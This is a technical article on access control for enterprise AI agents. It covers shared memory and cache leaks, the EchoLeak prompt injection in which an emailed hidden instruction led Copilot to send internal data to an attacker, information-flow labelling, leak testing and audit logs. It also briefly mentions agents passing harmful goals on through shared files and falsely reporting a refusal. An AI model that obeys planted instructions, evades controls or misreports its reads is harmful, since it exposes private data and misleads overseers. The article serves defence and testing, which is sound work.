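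Existing products cover part of this. Slack stores its AI recaps for 90 days and deletes a recap earlier if a deletion policy removes the messages behind it. But if an automated workflow posts a channel summary as a message, the summary stays for as long as the organisation keeps messages. A rule triggered by deletion also doesn't help the company here, because the complaints still exist and only the account manager's permission has ended. According to Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain*, Microsoft's Copilot keeps prompts, responses and citations as activity history for a period that administrators set. A shorter period limits the exposure, and the citations could help a company find the answers that used a particular file.

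### One user's results in another user's answer

Agents often share a memory, a cache or a working folder. Suppose the application saves each answer under the text of the question to avoid repeating slow searches. The head of support asks for the open complaints about customer 4471. When a new recruit later types the same words, the application returns the saved answer without running a search, so it never applies the search's permission filter.

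The simplest remedy is to save each answer under both the question and the user. If that makes the cache too small to be useful, the application can share an answer with another user after checking that the new user can access its sources, as in the steps above.

The same thing happens when agents store information from all their users in one memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, a study that traced disclosures between users to searches of such a shared memory. In MemLeak's tests with artificial users, three measures could each block this path: giving each user a separate store, filtering the search by owner, and checking each result's owner before the model received it. These are the document-search methods described earlier, applied to memories.

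Labelling memories without enforcing the labels is much weaker. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) tested agents with stored preferences that were each labelled with the name of the user they came from. The prompt said that the current user's preferences took priority, but agents still applied other people's. In one case an agent followed another user's preference for having the same drink hot, and in another it followed a different user's preference for business-class flights. A wrong drink does little harm, but a model could confuse users' complaint files in the same way.

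A company also has to decide who can read a new memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026) sensibly requires that a write to shared memory keep or narrow the data's scope and never silently widen it. Only the account manager should therefore be able to read a note from her private conversation until someone with authority over the data shares it more widely.

Agents can still pass information to later agents when the memory tool is restricted. The memory-security survey describes an experiment in which researchers gave agents harmful goals and turned off their memory tool. Some agents passed the goals to later agents through shared files. Working folders therefore need the same owner checks as memory, or the application should clear them between users.

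### Data sent outside the company

Even with pass-through, an agent that follows a planted instruction can leak any data its user is allowed to read. In January 2025, Aim Security, a security startup, discovered such a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot and named it EchoLeak. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports Aim's and Microsoft's accounts of the flaw. An outside attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When Copilot processed the email, it could collect internal information available to that employee and send it to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything.

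Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft, which attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Aim waited until Microsoft had finished before publishing on 11 June. A Microsoft spokesperson told Goldman that the company had updated its products and that the flaw hadn't affected customers, who didn't need to do anything. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft classified the flaw as critical and fixed it on its own servers. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* also quotes Microsoft as finding no real-world exploitation.

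Giving Copilot a narrower collection to search would have limited how much data could leak, but it would not have prevented the leak. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* (Willison, 2025) identifies three conditions that together make such leaks possible: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the leak.

Microsoft (2025) described its general defence the following month. It trains detectors and writes protective prompts, but it designs its products assuming that some injections will get past them, so it also uses fixed rules to block known ways of sending data out. For example, after an outside researcher reported a leak through images in an assistant's answers, Microsoft blocked that route and then looked for variants, such as certain untrusted links. Fixed rules work no matter what the model has read, but they cover only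 the routes somebody has thought of. An assistant that displays images, follows links and calls tools has many possible routes.

### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control puts labels on the data itself, replacing separate rules for each route. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) expresses the two usual labels as the questions "who may observe this data?" and "what sources influenced this data?"

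Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, show how the labels combine. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read text based on both. The result also counts as untrusted if either document is untrusted. Software outside the model then applies two rules before each tool call:

- **Confidentiality.** The agent may send data to a destination only if everyone who can read that destination may read the data.
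- **Integrity.** The agent may take a consequential action only if trusted data led to it.

The table follows a planted instruction through the complaints assistant. "Context" means everything the model has read so far in the task.

| Step | Who may read the context | Is the context trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| The account manager types her request | Anyone | Yes |
| The assistant reads a customer's letter | Support staff, lawyers and account managers | No |
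| The assistant reads a legal note | Lawyers and account managers | No |
| The model tries to email an outside address | The software refuses under both rules | The software refuses under both rules |

The confidentiality rule also covers the five-person channel, since the software would compare the people allowed to read the answer with the members of the channel. If the application saves labels with memories and cached answers, the rule covers those too. It handles withdrawn access only if the labels refer to current permissions, because a fixed list of names from last week would still include the account manager.

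Labels don't stop every leak. Costa and colleagues' guarantee covers only direct movement of data, so an attacker who can see which tools the agent calls may still infer a little about the private data from its choices. Preventing that would require blocking almost every public action after the agent reads anything private.

#### Why labels block legitimate work

Nobody can yet tell exactly which parts of its context a model used. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that the software therefore has to assume the output carries every label from the input. Restrictions accumulate until nearly all the data has every label, a problem known as label creep. After the assistant reads one customer's letter, the integrity rule would stop it from sending even a harmless meeting invitation for the rest of the task.

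FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, reduces this problem by hiding restricted results from the main model. The model receives only a placeholder, which it can pass to another tool without reading the contents. If it needs information from the result, a second model with no tools reads the text and returns an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools.

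With the rules on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic labelled agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With the rules off, its extra mechanisms reduced completed tasks by 6.3%. Both models are long out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents, but the blocking doesn't depend on the model.

Restricting an answer to a fixed form also doesn't make it safe to act on. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a source that can reply only "yes" or "no" when the system asks whether a confidential draft is ready for outside release. A "yes" is enough to release the draft, so the software has to check whether that source has the authority to approve the release.

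#### What better design can save

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated how labels spread among several agents. The simulation generated tasks of up to 20 tool calls, marked some calls as sensitive, and measured the share of calls that ran under a sensitive label. The higher that share, the more work the rules would probably block.

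Assigning the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents lowered that share in every arrangement tested. Sending messages directly between agents also helped, because a coordinator that relays all the messages accumulates all their labels. With five agents and four sensitive calls, using a central coordinator raised the share by about 5 percentage points compared with direct messages.

More agents reduced the spread further but created more connections to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, 5 agents have 10 connections and 20 agents have 190. Even the best arrangement left many calls under a sensitive label. Gregory and colleagues conclude that a company also needs a safe way to remove labels. They ran no language models, so their results can guide design but don't predict how many tasks a real system would block.

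*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for removing labels that the data doesn't need. The tool measures how strongly the model attended to each input while writing its output. A separate readout, trained on labelled examples, then estimates which inputs the output used. On recorded tool calls from an agent under attack, the tool removed half of the unnecessary labels, with a miss rate of 3.9%. A rule against consequential actions based on untrusted data still blocked all 34 of the attackers' calls.

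The tool adds little delay. Checking a finished call took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds, and recording the information while the model wrote added about 2% to generation time. The tool can also use an open model to analyse a closed model's calls.

Misses are the more serious problem, because each one removes a restriction that the data needed. Xu and colleagues let the operator choose a maximum average miss rate, but the guarantee assumes that new calls resemble the ones used to set it, and attackers have an incentive to write text that breaks this assumption. The possible gain is also limited in ordinary programs, since only 12 to 14% of the inputs in their main dataset failed to reach the output. It seems reasonable to use such a tool to reduce unnecessary approval requests, but not to release salary or medical records automatically.

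#### What happens when labels are missing

These rules depend on accurate labels. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a system that labels records by their origin and owner instead of asking the model what looks sensitive. It checks every attempt to write or share data outside the agent's conversation. Across eight kinds of attack, FlowSeal leaked between 0 and 3.3% of the protected items. An earlier defence that relied on a carefully written prompt leaked 43.8 to 75.6% under the paper's three new attacks, all of which used ordinary requests. FlowSeal completed 72.4% of legitimate tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences.

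That is a modest drawback, but the test leaves out two important threats. Shim and colleagues assume trustworthy tools and don't try to defend against prompt injection. FlowSeal still uses a model to judge whether a proposed message reveals a protected record, although that model doesn't receive the attacker's conversation.

In 2026, FIDES became an experimental part of Microsoft's toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) acknowledges that a tool without a label counts as trusted and public. If someone forgets to label the complaints tool, the software will let the agent post complaints anywhere. A company using this version should refuse to connect unlabelled tools, just as a search filter should refuse unlabelled chunks.

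Labels can also disappear between systems. Microsoft says that a sensitivity label on a team or site doesn't pass to the items inside it. When Copilot summarises a chat from a team labelled "Confidential", the summary doesn't show that label. A company that relies on labels to control disclosure must therefore label the individual items.

### When simpler measures are enough

Most companies won't need full information-flow control for every agent. The table compares it with three measures that are easier to add.

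| Measure | Shared channel | Withdrawn access and shared state | Data sent outside | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict destinations | Helps only by keeping the agent out of the channel | No protection | Blocks destinations that aren't on the list | Keeping the list current |
| Require approval | Works if the approver knows what every member may read | Little protection, because reuse often goes unnoticed | Works if the approver sees the full content and destination | Staff time and careless approvals |
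| Separate the agents | No protection | Helps if each agent has its own memory | Works if no free text passes between them | Some tasks become impossible |
| Label the data | Checks the members automatically | Works if saved items keep labels tied to current permissions | Checks every destination that the software controls | Labelling work and blocked tasks |

Restricting destinations should come first, because it takes little effort and doesn't depend on the model. For example, the assistant might be allowed to write only to company addresses and load images only from company servers. Someone has to keep the list of approved destinations current, however. Kolhe describes a case in which a domain on Salesforce's approved list had expired, so someone else could buy it for $5 and receive data there. An approved destination can also be open to people who shouldn't see the data, as the shared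 channel is.

Separating the agents removes one of Willison's three conditions, because no agent reads both web pages and private data. This works well for a research assistant and a payroll assistant, but less well for complaints, because a customer's letter is both private and untrusted. For complaints, the company can have a model without tools read the letter and return only a category from a fixed list, which a second agent with tools then acts on. The second agent never sees the letter, so a person has to write any reply that depends on its details. Microsoft recommends taking away an agent's permissions after each use, but this doesn't replace separation, because data the agent has already read stays in its context.

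Restricted destinations and a check on saved conversations are enough for an assistant that answers one person in private, sends nothing outside and keeps no long-term memory. If it is added to group chats, it also needs the overlap rule. Labels are worth adding when the same agent has to read private records, read text from strangers and send messages, and the company can't split those jobs between agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that such an agent will sometimes have a legitimate reason to release restricted information, and suggests human authorisation for those cases. Asking only when a label blocks an action gives the approver far fewer requests than asking before every message.

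## Testing the limits and keeping a record

Before releasing the complaints assistant, a team has to find out whether the running system enforces the limits in its design. Ordinary conversations are a poor test because a well-behaved model rarely tries to retrieve another customer's complaints, so the limits may never be triggered.

### Setting up the test

1. **Create test users with known permissions.** Include someone with very little access and someone with a great deal.
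2. **Mark the restricted documents.** Put a unique random string in each one, along with an invented fact, such as a refund of $4,817. The string reveals exact copies, and the fact helps to catch paraphrases.
3. **Write down the correct result for every user and document** before running anything.
4. **Confirm that the test can detect a leak.** Turn off the permission check in a test copy of the system, as Arceo and Narsing did for half of their configurations. If the test still reports no leaks, the test is broken.

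For the complaints assistant, the expected results might start like this:

| Test user | Complaint 1183 | Complaint from another region | Legal memo | Travel policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account manager, north | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |
| Account manager, south | Refuse | Allow | Refuse | Allow |
| Company lawyer | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Employee outside both teams | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |

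The nine permitted reads matter as much as the seven forbidden ones, because a system that refuses everything leaks nothing.

### Calling the tools directly

The tester signs in as each user, obtains the tokens the assistant would use, and sends tool calls from a script. This puts the tester in the position of an attacker who controls everything the model writes. The script should try:

- a customer, document or tenant that the user may not see;
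- an extra argument naming a different user, in case the server trusts it;
- far more rows than the assistant normally requests;
- a tool that the application never offers to this user;
- the same record by another route, such as an export, a linked document or a saved answer;
- an action whose recipient or amount has changed since approval.

Limits shared between agents need their own test. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that may buy one item and delegates to two purchasing agents. Each stays within its own limit of one, but together they buy two. The tester should start both purchasing agents at the same time and count the purchases.

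The team can then repeat some of the tests through the model, with instructions planted in the marked letters. These runs also test conversation memory and helper agents, which a script may miss.

A leak occurs when a data system returns a forbidden record, whatever the agent writes afterwards. The agent might read the legal memo and leave it out of its answer, or falsely tell the user that the system refused the request. Most of the violations in Zhao and Lin's benchmark were premature reads, which may not show in the agent's answer. The tester should therefore count leaks from the data system's log. Searching outgoing messages and saved memories for the marks will catch data that left by another route.

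### Broken identities

In the next tests, the tester sends requests with a damaged identity, as Baig and colleagues did on their live server. The tester should also send a valid token to confirm that the server still accepts one.

| What the tester sends | Correct result |
|---|---|
| A valid token | The permitted records |
| No token, or an expired one | Error 401 |
| A token with the user's name altered | Error 401, because the signature no longer matches |
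| A valid token for a different service | Error 401 |
| A read-only token with a request to update | Error 403 |
| A valid token for a user who belongs to no groups | Only what every employee may read |
| A valid token while the permission service is offline | No restricted records |

The last case is easy to forget because it needs a working token and a broken permission service. A developer may have let requests through when the permission check times out, so that a brief fault wouldn't interrupt anyone's work. An attacker who can overload the service could then bypass the check.

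### Timing a withdrawn permission

To measure how long access lasts after it is revoked, the tester runs a script that reads a marked document every few seconds while an administrator removes the user's permission in the usual way. The delay is the time from the removal to the last successful read. The tester needs a separate measurement for each route to the data, including the database, the search index, saved conversations and every outside vendor.

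Delays can add up. Suppose the authorization server updates its copy of group memberships every 15 minutes and writes a user's groups into tokens that last 60 minutes. If the account manager loses her access just after an update, she can still get a token with her old groups almost 15 minutes later and use it for another hour, so her access can last almost 75 minutes. A single test might show a much shorter delay, depending on when it started, so the script should keep requesting new tokens as well as using old ones, and the team should repeat the test at different times. The team should also compare the longest delay it measures with the total it calculates from the settings.

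Zhou and Zhang point out that cancelling an agent's credential doesn't cancel a request it has already submitted, and that a helper agent can continue after the first agent's plan has changed. The tester should withdraw permission while an email is waiting to go out and while a helper is working, then check whether the email is still sent and whether the helper continues. The agent's owner should also try to switch it off, and someone should time that too.

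### What a clean result proves

If each request has a probability p of leaking, the chance of seeing no leaks in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n**

A higher leak rate would have produced at least one leak more than 95% of the time.

| Trials without a leak | 95% upper bound on the leak rate | Leaks in 10,000 similar requests at that rate |
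|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | About 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 10 |

The trials have to be independent. If a tester sends ten prompts 30 times each and every repeat gives the same result, the 300 trials provide only as much information as ten, and the upper bound is about 26%. Varying the users, tools and documents is more useful than repeating a prompt. If the team finds a leak and fixes it, the count starts again from zero because the earlier trials tested a different system.

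The bound also applies only to requests like the ones in the test. An attacker can study the refusals, change their approach and keep using whatever works, so a request that no tester thought of may leak every time. Even an unskilled attacker can succeed by trying repeatedly. At a leak rate of 0.3%, which 1,000 clean trials can't rule out, 1,000 independent attempts give an attacker a 95% chance of at least one success.

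### Checking the structure as well

A structural check examines what the controls permit instead of waiting for something to go wrong. Zhou and Zhang state the condition that it should establish:

**effects the controls allow ⊆ effects the approved policy permits**

The controls may block some work that the policy permits, but they must not allow anything the policy forbids. Software can test this automatically if the controls and the policy are both written in a simple enough rule language, each tool's description lists every resource the tool might access, and nothing can bypass the controls.

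For a fixed access rule, the team can often test every case instead of a sample. For example, 200 roles and 5,000 document groups make 1,000,000 combinations, which a program can check in about 17 minutes at one millisecond each. The rule itself then needs no statistical bound, though the team still has to establish that every request passes through it.

The team should therefore also:

- list every login the agent can use, and confirm that none of them is exempt from the database's row rules;
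- try to reach each data system from the agent's machine without going through the gateway;
- search settings, working folders and logs for forgotten credentials;
- calculate the agent's reach again whenever a tool, role or data source changes.

*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a reason for the credential search. It warns that companies often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that an agent may find abandoned credentials and use them to gain more access.

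Tool updates need the same attention because, as Zhou and Zhang note, a tool might begin forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same. Tests that passed before the update are weak evidence of how the new version behaves.

### Testing for wrongly refused access

When an agent gives incomplete answers, teams are tempted to widen its access, and users usually can't tell whether the permission filter, the search or the model caused the problem.

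To find the problem before release, the tester acts as each test user and, for every document that user is permitted to see, asks a question that only that document answers. The tester then checks the server log to see whether the search returned it. The test index should be as large as the real one, because Arceo and Narsing's system leaked nothing but found almost none of the right documents once its index had grown. Each test user needs a separate result, because an average can hide poor results for the users with the least access, who are often the worst affected.

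The formula for leaks also applies to wrongful refusals. If the system returns all 300 permitted documents in independent trials, their rate is probably below about 1%. The team should decide on an acceptable rate before the test. If the measured rate is higher, the log should record which rule blocked each request, so that someone can fix that rule or add a missing label without widening other access.

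### What the log has to record

After release, the log is the main evidence of who read what. Suppose an investigator finds these lines in the complaints database's log:

```text
14:02:07  svc-assistant  read  complaints   38 rows
14:02:08  svc-assistant  read  complaints  412 rows
14:02:08  svc-assistant  read  complaints    5 rows
```

The account manager, the head of support and a new recruit were all using the assistant at 14:02. The head of support is allowed to read all 412 complaints, but the other two are not. No one can tell from the log which of them received the rows, because it records only the assistant's shared account, `svc-assistant`.

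The application's log might show three questions in the same two seconds. Matching them to entries in the database log by time would be guesswork, since the agent can make several calls for one question and the two clocks may differ. Bradshaw imagines a similar investigation, in which a purchasing agent running on a reused service account has changed suppliers' bank details. The evidence consists of chat traces, prompt fragments and tool logs, none of which shows clearly what happened.

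A fuller record of the second read could settle the matter:

| Field | Sample value | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| User | Employee 2087, from the verified token | Whose request it was |
| Agent | Complaints assistant, version 14 | Which software acted |
| Task | 5512 | Which question led to the call |
| Credential | Token 90c1, issued at 14:01 | Which grant of access the agent used |
| Query scope | All customers, read only, rule version 31 | What the system permitted at that moment |
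| Result | 412 rows, with their identifiers | What the agent received |
| Approval | Not required | Whether a person agreed to the action |

If employee 2087 is the head of support, the read was legitimate. If 2087 is the recruit, the query scope shows that the system applied the wrong rule, and the rule's version helps the investigator find when the mistake began.

Software outside the model has to fill in these fields, and every component, including any helper agent, should copy the same task number. The credential field must contain the token's identifier and never the token itself, because anyone who can read the log could use the token.

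The result can also be "unknown". If the mail server stops responding after the assistant submits a reply, the reply may or may not have gone out. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a record of the request, its unknown outcome and the authorization behind it until someone can establish what happened. An identifier that stays the same across attempts lets the mail server recognise a repeat. But an agent that retries may reword the message or choose a different tool, so the second attempt may look like a new action.

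#### Protecting the log and judging approvals

An attacker who takes over the agent will want to alter the log, so the data systems should write the log to storage that the agent can't change. Each record can include a hash of the one before it, which makes a later edit or deletion detectable. Someone who controls the storage could still recalculate the whole chain, so the company should regularly copy the latest hash somewhere else.

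The log should identify documents without copying their text, or it will become another store of complaints that needs its own access rules. The log also reveals what employees have been asking about. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks what identifying an agent implies for the person it acts for, and a company should consider this question when deciding who may read the log and how long to keep it.

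The user named in a log may not have wanted the logged action. If an agent runs on an employee's computer under her own account, the log will show her name for everything it does. NIST warns that this undermines non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that a person can't credibly deny an action. An instruction planted in a document creates a similar doubt, even when the log names both the user and the agent. Recording which documents the model had read before each call would help an investigator trace the instruction to its source.

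Approvals can be weak evidence too. NIST compares frequent approval requests to attacks that flood people with sign-in prompts until they accept one, and warns that habitual clicking defeats the accountability that approval should provide. The log should therefore include exactly what the approver saw and how long the page was open, because someone who approves a long message one second after it appears probably hasn't read it.

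### NIST's questions about delegation and audit

In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked for public comments on a possible NIST project to apply existing identity standards to agents. This concept paper poses questions and doesn't set requirements. Existing methods can answer some of its questions about delegation and audit, at least in part:

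| Question in the concept paper | What a company can do now |
|---|---|
| How should an agent receive authority to act on someone's behalf? | Use a delegation token that names both the user and the agent |
| How can a system tie an agent's identity to a person's for approvals? | Tie each approval to one person and the exact action |
| May a user see an answer that combines several sources? | Check the user's access to every source, though a combination can be more sensitive than its parts |
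| How can agents log actions and intent so that others can verify the record? | Protect the record of actions with hashes; no comparable method exists for intent |
| How can a company trace an action to human authorization that nobody can deny? | Link the token, task and approval, and keep what the approver saw |

Intent is the hardest thing to log. A model can write a reason for each call, but an attacker who controls its output can also control the reason. These reasons may help an investigator, but they can't show that an action was authorised.

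Booth and colleagues limit the project to agents inside organisations, excluding outside agents that come from untrusted sources. They also exclude retrieval-augmented generation, so a company shouldn't expect guidance from the project on permission filters for document search.

The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of a 10 November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has published several related documents since February. The August article draws on the responses and recommends short-lived, narrowly scoped credentials that belong to the agent. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. These are relevant to the withdrawal tests because they cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for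 federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026). *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the August series on 27 October.

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which runs the project, has also released a summary of the comments. It now takes feedback on a rolling basis, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI". According to the concept paper, the centre will produce a practice guide with example systems built in its laboratories, but the demonstration project was still being planned in November 2026.
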